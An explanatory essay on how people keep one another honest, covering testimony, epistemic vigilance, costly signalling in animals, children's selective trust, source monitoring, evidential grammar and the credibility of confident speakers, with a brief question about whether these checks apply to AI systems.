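# Gossip, Punishment of Liars and Epistemic Vigilance: How People Keep Each Other Honest, and Whether It Works on AI

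## Why can people usually believe what others tell them?

People learn most of what they know from others. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the sun, and nobody remembers being born, yet people hold firm beliefs about that distance and about their own date of birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history, science, politics and facts about one another among the things people learn this way. Philosophers use the word testimony for anything a speaker says or writes as true that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. A neighbour's remark that the bridge is closed is testimony, and so is an encyclopedia article. David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018) recounts how philosophers disagree about the way testimony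 gives people knowledge, though most agree that it does.

This dependence carries a risk, because speakers often gain by misleading. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have described several checks that limit the danger. Hearers assess whether to believe what they are told, using mental processes called epistemic vigilance. They also remember who told them what, and they warn others about liars through gossip, which here means talk about an absent person, favourable or not. Finally, they impose sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a norm and range from ridicule to exclusion or physical harm. These checks developed among people who have to live with the consequences of what they say. People now ask AI systems many of their questions, and it is far from obvious that the same checks work on such systems.

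A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone will believe it. Suppose someone tells a traveller that his train leaves from platform 4. If the speaker is wrong because he trusted last year's timetable, he has made an honest mistake. If he believes the platform is wrong and wants the traveller to miss the train, he has lied, even if the railway moved the train to platform 4 that morning. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) reports that lies and honest mistakes affect a speaker's reputation differently, and that people tend to accept an assertion as proper when it is sincere and rests on suitable evidence. By that standard, a sincere speaker with no evidence still breaks a rule, although he does not lie.

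### What the hearer wants and what the speaker wants

On average, other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't. If honest mistakes were the only risk, we could do well by believing almost everything we're told. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that the larger risk arises because speakers and listeners have different interests. A listener pays attention because she expects to hear something true and relevant, while a speaker talks because he wants to affect her in some way, such as getting a sale, a vote, a favour or a better opinion of himself. It is therefore in his interest to say whatever is most likely to have that effect, whether or not it is true.

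Speakers and hearers often have overlapping interests. Parents gain nothing by misleading the children they are teaching, and two people carrying a wardrobe downstairs gain nothing by misleading each other. Sperber and colleagues add that when a truth and a falsehood would serve a speaker equally well, the speaker has reason to prefer the truth because it is easier to manage. But people also talk to many others whose interests rarely match their own exactly, so it is puzzling that communication usually works. If speakers misled whenever it suited them, hearers would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have little reason to talk.

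One answer is that people trust by nature. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid proposed this in 1764 (reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*). He thought that God had given people a principle of veracity, which inclines them to speak the truth, and a matching principle of credulity, which inclines them to believe what others say. He remarked that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for every lie. Credulity is "unlimited in children" until they meet with deceit, and Reid took this as evidence that it is innate. If it came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would be weakest in infants and grow with age, but the opposite happens. Other philosophers think people need independent reasons to believe what they are told. John Locke had held that adopting other people's opinions does not add to our knowledge, even when those opinions happen to be true. Present-day "reductionists"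 hold that a hearer gains knowledge from testimony only if her own perception or inference gives her grounds for accepting it. Reid's answer to any such demand was that most people could not find reasons for a thousandth part of what others tell them, and that a child who waited for reasons could never learn anything.

Reid may well be right that nobody could live by checking everything, but hearers can still keep watch. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People stroll among strangers without fear of collision, but they all track each other's paths, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone lurches. Their trust rests on that mutual watchfulness. Most talk is honest, they argue, partly because watchful hearers give speakers fewer chances to benefit from dishonesty. On this view, what speakers stand to lose by lying explains trust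 as much as hearers' good nature does.

### Two kinds of cost

Biologists faced a similar puzzle about animals. A bird that exaggerates its strength may win a mate or a meal, so why doesn't every bird exaggerate, and why do rivals still pay attention? According to costly signalling theory, false signals harm the sender. Some of the harm comes from producing the signal, and some comes later from how other animals respond to it.

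The standard example of a production cost is the peacock's tail. A large tail takes energy to grow and exposes the bird to predators, so a sickly male cannot sustain a tail as large as a healthy male's. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, explain why the cost has to lie in the tail itself. The tail signals genetic quality, which shows only much later, in the survival and fertility of the offspring. A peahen cannot check a male's quality before she mates, and she cannot punish him afterwards if his tail misled her.

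Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that signals stay honest because a cheat would lose more than it gained, and that an honest sender need not give up anything. They reject the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that waste makes a signal believable. Lachmann and colleagues had already made the point with a deliberately crude example. Suppose a bird can advertise any strength up to its real strength without losing anything, but dies if it advertises more. The penalty will keep every bird honest without any bird incurring it, and each will advertise its real strength. This correction matters a good deal for human speech, because honest words take almost no effort to produce.

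House sparrows are the usual example of penalties that come afterwards. Males have a black bib on the throat, which takes little energy to grow, and in the classic account a bigger bib marks a better fighter. A rival can test a male's strength by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack a male whose bib overstates his strength. The evidence for this account is weak. Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, pooled 19 studies, six of them unpublished, and found only a small and uncertain link between bib size and dominance. In the unpublished data the link was essentially zero. If bib size does not reflect strength, there is no honest signal for the attacks to protect. Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio (2026), in *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know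 About Badges of Status*, re-analysed data on 54 species and concluded that "the jury is still out" on the broader idea that patches of colour serve as badges of status.

A cooperative fish with a horizontal stripe on its face offers firmer evidence. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment in which researchers darkened or paled the stripe so that it gave a false signal. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times more aggression than controls, and those with paled stripes 1.5 times more, so other fish punished false signals in both directions. Paper wasps may be another case. Researchers can alter a wasp's facial markings to make a meek individual look aggressive, and *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* cites work suggesting that punishment keeps the markings reliable. But Sánchez-Tójar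 and colleagues cite several studies that challenge the wasps' badge as well.

Animals can retaliate against a bluffer by attacking it, or they can stop paying attention to it. Marsili cites ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, which ignore or exclude individuals that often give unreliable signals, so the sender loses influence without a fight. This does not necessarily mean that the animals distrust the sender. Vervets and rhesus monkeys do not act on alarm calls from an individual that has given a series of false ones, but Sperber and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that they treat the calls as noise. The distinction hardly matters for deterrence, since the caller loses its audience either way.

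An animal or a person who retaliates against a liar spends time and risks injury, while much of the benefit goes to the people or animals the liar would have fooled next. Everyone therefore has some reason to leave retaliation to others, and Lachmann and colleagues concede that a full theory would have to explain why punishing is worth the punisher's while. Avoidance is easier to explain, because a hearer who ignores a bad source protects herself, although she needs another source to turn to.

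### Why cheap talk can still be honest

Saying "I am rich" takes no more effort than saying "I am poor", so the effort of producing a signal, which keeps the peacock's tail honest, cannot keep speech honest. Lachmann and colleagues use an imaginary language of six words to show that penalizing individual words would not help either. A man asks a kinsman for food by naming an item (goat, rabbit or apple) and then a number (one, two or three). To stop him from asking for two goats when he needs only one, the word "two" would have to carry a large penalty. But then nobody would ask for two apples. The penalty has to depend on the claim as a whole, and the people who hear and understand the claim can impose it.

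Unlike the fish, people mostly punish falsehoods that help the speaker or hurt the hearer. This makes sense, since those are the ones speakers have a motive to tell. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a used car that runs 20 miles to the gallon. If he says 30 and the buyer finds out, he may face a lawsuit, a fist-fight or a campaign against his reputation. If he says 10, he is just as far from the truth, but the buyer will probably let it pass.

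Marsili extends the animal theory to people chiefly through reputation, an opinion of someone that spreads through a group as people repeat it. A speaker known for lying loses credibility and standing. People also keep track of who is helpful and reliable, so a reliable informant can gain status and influence. Gossip increases both the penalty and the reward, because what a speaker says to one person may affect his standing with many. Honesty can then be a sound long-run policy even when telling a particular truth hurts the speaker. Sperber and colleagues note that the balance between short-run harm and long-run benefit depends on how heavily a person discounts the future, which is one reason some people may really be more trustworthy than others.

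Social costs deter only if they are big enough. Marsili notes that they must offset what the speaker could gain by deceiving, and Lachmann and colleagues expect cheap talk to give way to costlier signals where the expected gains from deception exceed the expected costs of sanctions. One can put this deterrence condition in symbols. Lying does not pay when

d × n × c > b

where d is the chance that the lie comes to light, n is the number of people who then hear of it, c is what the liar loses with each of them, and b is what he gains if his hearer believes him.

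Suppose a trader sells a lame animal as sound. He gains b = 10 from the sale, the chance of exposure is d = 0.1, and he loses c = 2 in future dealings with each person who learns of the trick. If only the buyer ever learns of it, then n = 1 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, so lying pays. It would pay even if exposure were certain, because the loss would still be only 2. If the buyer tells the village, so that n = 60, the expected loss rises to 0.1 × 60 × 2 = 12, which is more than the trader gains, even though he is no more honest than before and the buyer is no better at judging animals. The gain and the expected loss are equal at n = 50. Because the three terms multiply, telling more people can make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to a point. If the chance of exposure falls to 0.05, the expected loss among the same 60 people is 6, and lying pays again.

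The figures are illustrative, and the condition omits both moral motives and the rewards for honesty, which would make lying less attractive. Many people would not cheat the buyer however much they stood to gain, and Reid, who found truth "always at the door of my lips", doubted that people normally need a motive for speaking it. The formula also treats all hearers as equally important to the speaker and holds the gain fixed as the audience grows, whereas Marsili points out that a message with wider reach can bring larger rewards as well as larger risks.

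Some speakers can avoid the loss even after someone has caught on. A driver who wonders aloud to a policeman whether it might be best to take care of the ticket on the spot has offered a bribe, but can still deny it. Honest speakers are sometimes penalized when hearers mistake an error for a lie, which narrows the advantage of honesty. Marsili also observes that in a group of like-minded people, a falsehood that fits what the members already believe can improve the speaker's standing. In that case c is negative, and a larger audience makes lying more attractive.

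## What do hearers check before they believe?

A liar gains only if his hearer believes him. The deterrence condition assumes that the liar is believed and compares his gain with what he may lose later. But hearers can also withhold belief, and someone who expects them to do so has less reason to lie.

### Understanding a claim without yet believing it

A hearer has to understand a claim before she can doubt it, and understanding already requires a little trust. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with a dinner party. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought of Joan as a badly paid young academic. If he chose the interpretation that best fitted his existing beliefs, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, but that is true of nearly everyone and hardly worth saying. So he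 takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, which would be worth knowing if true.

To reach this interpretation, Andy must trust Barbara enough to be ready to change his mind about Joan, but he doesn't have to change it yet. While he works out what Barbara means, he also assesses whether to believe her. Sperber and colleagues suggest that a remark sets off both processes at once, and that either may stop early if the hearer is distracted or has too little information. A hearer who finds no reason to doubt the claim accepts it.

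Sperber and colleagues reject the view that people believe by default and examine a claim only when circumstances call for it. They argue that a hearer who was not already alert to the risk of being misinformed could not recognize those circumstances. This is a good objection, but it does not show how much hearers check, and Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

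### Checking the speaker

Source vigilance is the part of epistemic vigilance that assesses the speaker. A reliable speaker must be both competent, meaning she has genuine information on the subject, and benevolent, meaning she is willing to share it with this audience on this occasion. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much during the sale, but she now has a reason to mislead.

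Ideally, a hearer would adjust her trust to the topic, the audience and the occasion, but that takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression instead. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov (2006), who showed people photographs of faces and asked how trustworthy each person looked. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. The correlation for competence was only 0.52. The experiment measured how quickly people form an impression, not whether it is right. Other research has found that a speaker's manner is a poor guide to whether he is lying.

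### Checking the claim

Content vigilance means assessing the claim itself. Hearers can judge a few claims without trusting the speaker. Someone who says in French that he can speak a few words of French has proved it, and someone who says aloud that he is mute has refuted himself. Hearers have to compare most other claims with what they already believe.

She cannot search her whole memory every time someone speaks. Sperber and colleagues propose that she uses the beliefs that came to mind as she was working out what the speaker meant. Suppose Lucy says that Gil, whom the hearer believes to be a doctor, is only 22. Making sense of the remark brings to mind what the hearer knows about Gil and about doctors, including how long they train, and the conflict comes to light with little extra effort. When a claim conflicts with a belief in this way, there are three possible outcomes:

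- **The hearer rejects the claim.** A drunk in the street tells her that there is a white elephant around the corner. She has no reason to rely on him, so she keeps her belief that there are no elephants nearby.
- **She corrects her belief.** She had guessed from Gil's looks that he was in his early twenties, and Gil tells her he is 29. He knows his own age and she was only guessing.
- **She has to decide which of two trusted things to revise.** She is fairly confident that Gil is in his early twenties, but Lucy, whom she also trusts, says that he must be in his early thirties. She must lower her confidence either in her own estimate or in Lucy.

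In the last case, Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. If Lucy is often careless about ages, doubting her on this point barely affects the hearer's other beliefs. If neither change is clearly easier, the hearer usually has to stop and think.

This check compares a claim with the hearer's beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. A liar who knows those beliefs can tailor his story to them, and hearers may disbelieve an honest speaker who brings surprising news. The check also depends on the hearer recalling the relevant belief in time. Even so, it should stop the wilder falsehoods. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, is puzzled that some scams succeed with mentally capable people, given growing evidence that vigilance generally protects people against implausible information.

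### How a distrusted speaker can still persuade

A speaker who expects disbelief can offer an argument. Suppose Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, but Barbara thinks Steve has a new one. Andy probably wouldn't believe her if she simply contradicted him, so she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. If Andy had already noticed the visits without making the connection, he doesn't need to trust Barbara, because he can judge for himself how well they support her conclusion. If he hadn't noticed them, he has to take her word about the visits, but that may be easier to accept than her word about the girlfriend.

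Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who co-wrote the article with others, have built a general theory on this idea. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, people reason mainly to produce arguments that will convince others and to evaluate the arguments others give them. People are not very good at using reasoning to correct their intuitions and reach better conclusions on their own, which is its purpose in the traditional view. They fail simple logic problems, and they tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, a habit known as confirmation bias. This bias is useful to someone trying to win an argument, though it is a defect in someone trying to find the truth alone.

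Psychologists had documented confirmation bias long before Mercier and Sperber proposed their theory, so the theory explains the bias but did not predict it. Sperber and colleagues add that the bias seems to be absent from intuitive judgements, as one would expect if it is a feature of arguing. They also point out that it can help a group. When people disagree but want the right answer, each can look for reasons to support one position while the others look for flaws in it, so nobody has to examine every position. When they all agree from the start, nobody looks for flaws, and their views tend to become more extreme.

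Argument therefore lets people learn from speakers they don't trust, but they can still be misled, because a speaker can choose true premises that suggest a false conclusion. Barbara may know that Steve is going to New York to see a sick aunt.

### Do people believe first and doubt afterwards?

The best-known evidence against constant vigilance comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) contrasts two accounts of belief, drawn from Spinoza and Descartes. On the Cartesian account, people can understand a statement without taking a view on it, and then mark it in memory as true or false. On the Spinozan account, people believe whatever they understand, and must take an extra step to mark it as false. If the Spinozan account is right, distracting people while they assess a statement should lead them to mistake false statements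 for true ones, but not true statements for false ones.

To test this, the researchers showed 35 students 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". They told the students that the unfamiliar words were from Hopi, a Native American language, but had invented them so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, the students correctly identified 55 per cent of both the true and the false statements when no tone had interrupted them. The tone made no real difference to true statements (58 per cent) but cut correct answers on false ones to 35 per cent.

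The Spinozan account predicts this pattern, although each student saw only two interrupted statements of each kind. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care whether a twyrin was a doctor, and that nothing follows from learning that it isn't. Vigilance takes effort, so people may not bother when so little depends on the answer.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov tested a version of this objection in 2005, using short descriptions of people, some of which were informative when false. If "this person is liberal" is false, one can infer that the person is conservative, but if "this person walks barefoot to work" is false, one learns almost nothing. *More evidence against the Spinozan model* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2019) reports that Hasson and colleagues found Gilbert's effect only with descriptions that were uninformative when false. Other researchers found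 the effect when people knew little about the subject (whether toothpaste contains sulphur, for instance) but not when they knew a lot (whether soft soap is edible). This is what we would expect if hearers quickly compare claims with what they already know.

Guessing may also have distorted the original result. A student who remembered the sentence about the twyrin but had forgotten whether it was true might have guessed "true", since people usually say things because they are true. To check for this, Gilbert and colleagues included sentences the students had never seen. Students more often mistook these for false statements (8 per cent) than for true ones (3 per cent). But guesses about an unfamiliar sentence may differ from guesses about a familiar one, so Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated the Hopi task with 86 people and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing.

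| | No distraction | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, statements marked true | 54% | 54% |
| Correct answers, statements marked false | 46% | 36% |
| Estimated memory for the label "true" | 42% | 25% |
| Estimated memory for the label "false" | 23% | 19% |
| Guessed "true" when unable to remember the label | 30% | 38% |

The correct answers reproduce Gilbert's pattern, but separate estimates of memory and guessing are evidence against his explanation. Distraction significantly reduced memory for "true" labels and had no significant effect on memory for "false" ones. Scores for true statements held up because distracted people guessed "true" more often. In a separate experiment with trivia questions, distraction impaired memory for both labels. Neither the Spinozan nor the Cartesian account fits both results, and Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people store whichever labels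 are useful at the time.

Some evidence still favours Gilbert. The philosophy paper *Belief* describes a 1993 experiment in which distracted people read a fictional police report and recommended a prison sentence. Details labelled as false still influenced the sentences they recommended, and those details are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein found that people misremembered statements as true even though they were explicitly marked as false, and that these statements affected their judgements, whether or not they were distracted. This suggests that falsehoods can still affect people who have been warned about them, but if distraction makes no difference, the reason is probably not that people lacked time to reject them.

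In all these experiments, the researchers told people which statements were true and then tested whether they remembered. In ordinary life nobody labels statements as true or false, so hearers have to judge from what they know of the speaker and the subject. The experiments are good evidence that a correction may not have a lasting effect, but much weaker evidence that people start out believing everything they hear.

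### Whom do children believe?

If vigilance is a normal part of conversation, it should appear early in life. Sperber and colleagues cite findings that 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Young children also notice who has been right before. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which two speakers named objects the children already knew, such as a ball or a shoe, and one speaker got more of the names right. The children then saw an unfamiliar object and chose which speaker to ask about it. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate speaker. Their preference was strong when she had made no mistakes and the other speaker had got everything wrong, but much weaker when both had made some mistakes.

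In another experiment, four-year-olds could ask either their own preschool teacher or a stranger. They preferred to ask the teacher at first, and continued to if she named familiar objects correctly, but switched to the stranger if she got them wrong.

An error can reflect ignorance or ill will, and Shafto and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a child might weigh these possibilities. The child hears a speaker give an object the name ℓ. She has to work out the correct name s, whether the speaker is knowledgeable (k) and whether the speaker is trying to help (h). By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence,

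P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

The child should give more weight to explanations that make the speaker's choice of name likely, and to those that seemed plausible beforehand.

In a simplified example, a child knows the right name and there are three possible wrong ones. She starts out 60 per cent confident that the speaker is knowledgeable and 60 per cent confident that the speaker is helpful, the values that best fitted the behaviour of four-year-olds. Assume that helpful speakers always say what they believe, unhelpful ones never do, and ignorant ones pick a belief at random. If the speaker gives the right name, the child's confidence rises to 78 per cent for knowledge and 91 per cent for helpfulness. If the speaker gives a wrong one, it falls to 44 and 33 per cent. Both figures fall because the child cannot yet tell a mistake from a lie.

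Children find it harder to deal with someone who is trying to deceive them. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a malevolent one. In the second, only children aged four or older understood that what a known liar told them was false. In the third, children began at around four to recognize a lie when they knew that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they improved through their fifth and sixth years. In one task, a speaker looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and a puppet warned the child that the speaker was "a big liar". When the speaker then pointed to a cup, four-year-olds tended to choose the other one.

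Younger children can be slow to learn to distrust someone who misleads them. In *Gullible's travel*, Mascaro and Morin (2014) describe a game in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. An adult, whom the experimenters described as "tricky", would keep the sticker if the child lost. She pointed to the empty bowl every time, but after ten rounds the youngest children still had not learned to choose the other one.

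Mascaro and Morin conclude that three-year-olds can doubt what people say but strongly expect it to be true. They think neither poor self-control nor an inability to grasp that a statement might be false is enough to explain why children this age believe a confident adult. Three-year-olds reject a confident speaker who contradicts what they can see. When an experimenter told them outright that a speaker's statement was "not true", they worked out where the hidden object was, although many later recalled that the speaker had pointed to the right place. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the change between three and four similarly comes from a change in how helpful children expect other people to be.

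Reid was therefore partly right about children's credulity. Three-year-olds start with a great deal of trust, but they already choose between speakers and reject claims that contradict what they see.

### Is vigilance evolved or learned?

Sperber and colleagues think that a disposition to be vigilant probably evolved along with human communication, because people who could not filter out misinformation would often have been harmed by what they heard. "Evolved" here means that people are ready to notice contradictions, past errors and signs of ill will, and to learn from them, not that babies are born suspicious. Sperber and colleagues expect social life to supply much of what vigilance needs to develop, and they allow that some of the abilities involved may have emerged through cultural evolution.

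The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, disputes how much vigilance explains. He draws on research into lie detection and animal signals to defend a more optimistic view, closer to Reid's. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. If he is right, the rarity of lies does not show that hearers have no need to watch for them. But the claim is hard to test directly, because nobody can observe a society without vigilant hearers.

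Much adult suspicion is clearly learned. Children have to find out, for example, that companies pay for the praise in their advertisements, and a person who had never seen an advertisement might well mistake one for news. Experience may also explain much of the change at around four. Mascaro and Morin suggest that small children can trust with little risk because the adults who care for them usually want what is good for them, and that children become warier as they spend more time with peers, whose interests conflict with theirs more often. *Epistemology for Beginners* adds that children can choose among playmates but not among carers, so they have more use for information about which playmates are reliable.

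Evidence of early vigilance cannot settle whether it is learned, because a three-year-old has already had three years to learn it. Studies in different societies help a little. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports a game played by children of the Hai||om, a people of northern Namibia. One child saw where a sweet was and gave another child a hint, and in some rounds the two were competing for it. Children mistrusted their rivals' hints even though the rivals did not deceive them. They got no feedback between rounds, so they cannot have learned this mistrust from the results of the game, but they may have learned it at home from brothers and sisters.

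The two views lead to different expectations about how people will treat a new kind of speaker. If vigilance consists mainly of general checks that evolved early, people should apply them to the new speaker straight away. They should notice when it contradicts what they know, makes visible mistakes or seems to have something to gain. They would misjudge it mainly when it gave misleading cues or none of the usual ones. If vigilance is mostly learned, people should at first treat the new speaker like the familiar speaker it most resembles. They would grow warier only after discovering that it had misled them or after others had warned them, and how much they trusted it would vary widely with their experience.

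*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019) reports an experiment with 81 children aged three and four. A malevolent character always indicated the empty box, using a marker or an arrow that was new to the children as a signal. Even the three-year-olds learned to avoid that box, whereas children of the same age in the sticker game went on following a pointing finger. Mascaro and Morin suggest that pointing is harder to distrust because it has so often been reliable. They note, though, that the children may have taken the unfamiliar signal to be an honest sign meaning "not this one", in which case they had learned what the signal meant rather than learning to distrust the character. If familiarity is the explanation, people would have to learn to trust a new kind of speaker that used an unfamiliar code, but they would start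 out trusting one that spoke ordinary language, as talking machines do, because they have learned to trust one another.

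## How do people remember who said what, and how sure they were?

A hearer can hold a speaker to account only if she remembers who made the claim. Suppose a villager hears that the path over the hill is safe, then discovers that a landslide blocked it last winter. If she remembers that her cousin told her, she can ask him how he knew, trust him less next time and warn the neighbours. If she remembers only the claim, she can't connect it to her cousin, so he loses nothing even if he lied.

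It also helps to remember how sure he said he was and how he claimed to know. A cousin who swore he had walked the path that morning is more to blame for being wrong than one who said it was probably fine, or that he was repeating what a shepherd had told him.

### Working out where a memory came from

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for the mental processes people use to work out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for studying these processes and applies it to eyewitness testimony, to people who mistake someone else's idea for their own, and to people who come to believe things they read in fiction. An encyclopedia entry with the same title gives everyday examples. You might try to remember whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it, or whether you read about an alien invasion in a tabloid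 or a news magazine. A witness might have to work out whether they saw the defendant holding a knife or heard about the knife later. Some mistakes are trivial, such as telling a joke to the person you heard it from, but people have also mistaken a dream for a real childhood event.

On this view, these mistakes are possible because people infer the source of a memory when they recall the event, rather than retrieving a stored label. They base the inference partly on how much detail they can remember.

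People mostly store their conclusions and forget how they reached them, since remembering the history of every belief would take too much storage. In *Why do we remember?* (2018), Mahr and Csibra argue that we need to remember where a belief came from chiefly when we have to justify ourselves to others. Their theory is about episodic memory, which is memory of an event together with a sense of having experienced it. You can know when and where a crowd stormed the Bastille, but you can't remember it in this sense. Mahr and Csibra object that a popular rival theory, that episodic memory exists because it helps people imagine the future, doesn't explain this sense of having been there.

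In their example, Jenny is out walking with John and worries that they have left the oven on. "I remember that we turned it off" should reassure her more than "we turned it off", because John is claiming firsthand knowledge and taking responsibility for being right. If Hanna says, "Mary told me that Mark was not at the party", she is responsible for whether Mary said this, but not for whether Mark was there. She can pass that second responsibility on to Mary only if she has access to Mary as her source.

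Some evidence fits this theory. Mahr and Csibra cite a study in which young Maya children tended to believe a speaker who said which way a hen had gone and added "because I have seen it" over a second speaker who gave no reason, even when the second speaker was more powerful. They also borrow the philosopher Jennifer Nagel's point that an expert's word is often more reliable than our own eyes. The distinction between seeing and being told is therefore much more useful for settling who has to answer for a claim than for judging whether the claim is accurate.

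The theory also predicts that people will adjust their memories to match what they have said in public. In a 2016 experiment, Cochran and colleagues secretly altered people's reports of a crime they had watched. Many didn't notice, and their memories changed to fit the altered reports. A memory system built for defending claims would produce this result, but so would one that was just suggestible. A sharper test would be whether people distort their memories less when they face a sceptical, well-informed audience. Mahr and Csibra predict that they will, but knew of no one who had tested it.

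### Grammar that marks the evidence

In English, a speaker can add "apparently" or "I hear", or leave the hearer to guess how he knows. Other languages build this information into their grammar, using forms that linguists call evidentials. Mahr and Csibra put the share at about a quarter of known languages. In some of these, speakers have to mark their evidence. Tariana, an Arawak language of the Brazilian Amazon, is a well-known example. Someone who says that José has played football must choose a verb ending that shows how he knows:

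| Tariana | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Juse irida di-manika-**ka** | José football he-play-SEEN | José has played football (I saw it) |
| Juse irida di-manika-**nihka** | José football he-play-INFERRED | José has played football (I infer it from what I can see) |
| Juse irida di-manika-**pidaka** | José football he-play-TOLD | José has played football (someone told me) |

The endings also place the game in the recent past. Tariana has two more endings, one for things the speaker heard or otherwise sensed without seeing, and one for things he assumes from general knowledge. Systems differ in how many distinctions they make, but all seem to separate direct from indirect evidence.

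A liar can use the ending for "seen" when he wasn't at the pitch, but then he has also lied about where he was, and someone may be able to check that. The ending for "told" is less useful for tracing the claim, because it doesn't identify the teller.

### Why sounding sure is a risk

Speakers also indicate how sure they are, and hearers find confident speakers more persuasive. If speakers lost nothing by sounding certain when they were wrong, everyone would sound certain and hearers would stop paying attention to confidence. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) propose in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confident speakers commit themselves to a claim by accepting a larger loss if it turns out to be false, which gives hearers a reason to believe them.

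Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues had already shown, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), that a confident witness who makes a mistake can seem less credible than an unsure one who makes the same mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions she made a mistake, putting a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one in the versions without the mistake, but less credible in the versions with it. In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who gave contradictory accounts of a car accident. They favoured the confident witness until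 they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves had been doing earlier that day, then switched to the unconfident one.

Vullioud and colleagues found the same reversal with advice. In three of their four experiments, participants received identical advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser. They were more likely to follow the confident one, but trusted the unconfident one more once the advice turned out to be wrong. Two of the experiments also tested whether confidence itself caused the loss of trust. Some participants had followed an adviser because he seemed confident, and others because he seemed competent. When the advice failed, the confident adviser lost more trust. This result supports the idea of commitment better than the reversal alone, since both advisers had persuaded people and both had been wrong.

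Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, repeated the comparison between confident and unconfident speakers. Each participant read one of four similar stories. In one, the participant is a supervisor who asks two colleagues why the projector is missing from the conference room. One is sure that Louis took it to the central office, while the other thinks so but isn't certain. Both are wrong, because someone had misplaced it. The supervisor then has to choose which colleague to give a demeaning project and which to ask for a kindergarten recommendation. Across the four stories, 27 of 37 participants (73 per cent) chose to punish the confident speaker, and 31 (84 per cent) chose to trust the unconfident one.

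People forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good reason to believe it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested this with another car accident scenario. Two witnesses identified the same passenger, one confidently and one hesitantly. In the first experiment, with 108 people, both witnesses were wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the second, with 109 people, both were right, but camera footage showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face.

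| Share who believed the confident witness | Wrong, with good evidence | Right, by luck |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 63% | 65% |
| After learning whether the witnesses were right | 22% | 74% |
| After learning what evidence they had | 63% | 49% |

Learning about the twin did not fully restore the confident witness's credibility. His average rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, began at 4.38, fell to 2.67 and then rose to 4.07.

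All these experiments used written stories, in which participants had little at stake and usually had to choose between two speakers. None of the experiments compared liars with speakers who were honestly mistaken. Mazzarella and colleagues also reprinted the two speakers' statements just before asking whom to punish and whom to trust, so their results show how people judge speakers when they have the exact words in front of them, which listeners seldom do in ordinary life.

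### Hedges and hints

A speaker who wants to risk less can hedge. According to Marsili, "maybe" persuades less than "certainly" but also helps or harms the speaker's reputation less. In the deterrence condition, a hedge lowers both the expected loss and the gain. Being too cautious seems to carry little further penalty. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's second experiment, the hesitant witness lost no credibility when he turned out to have been right.

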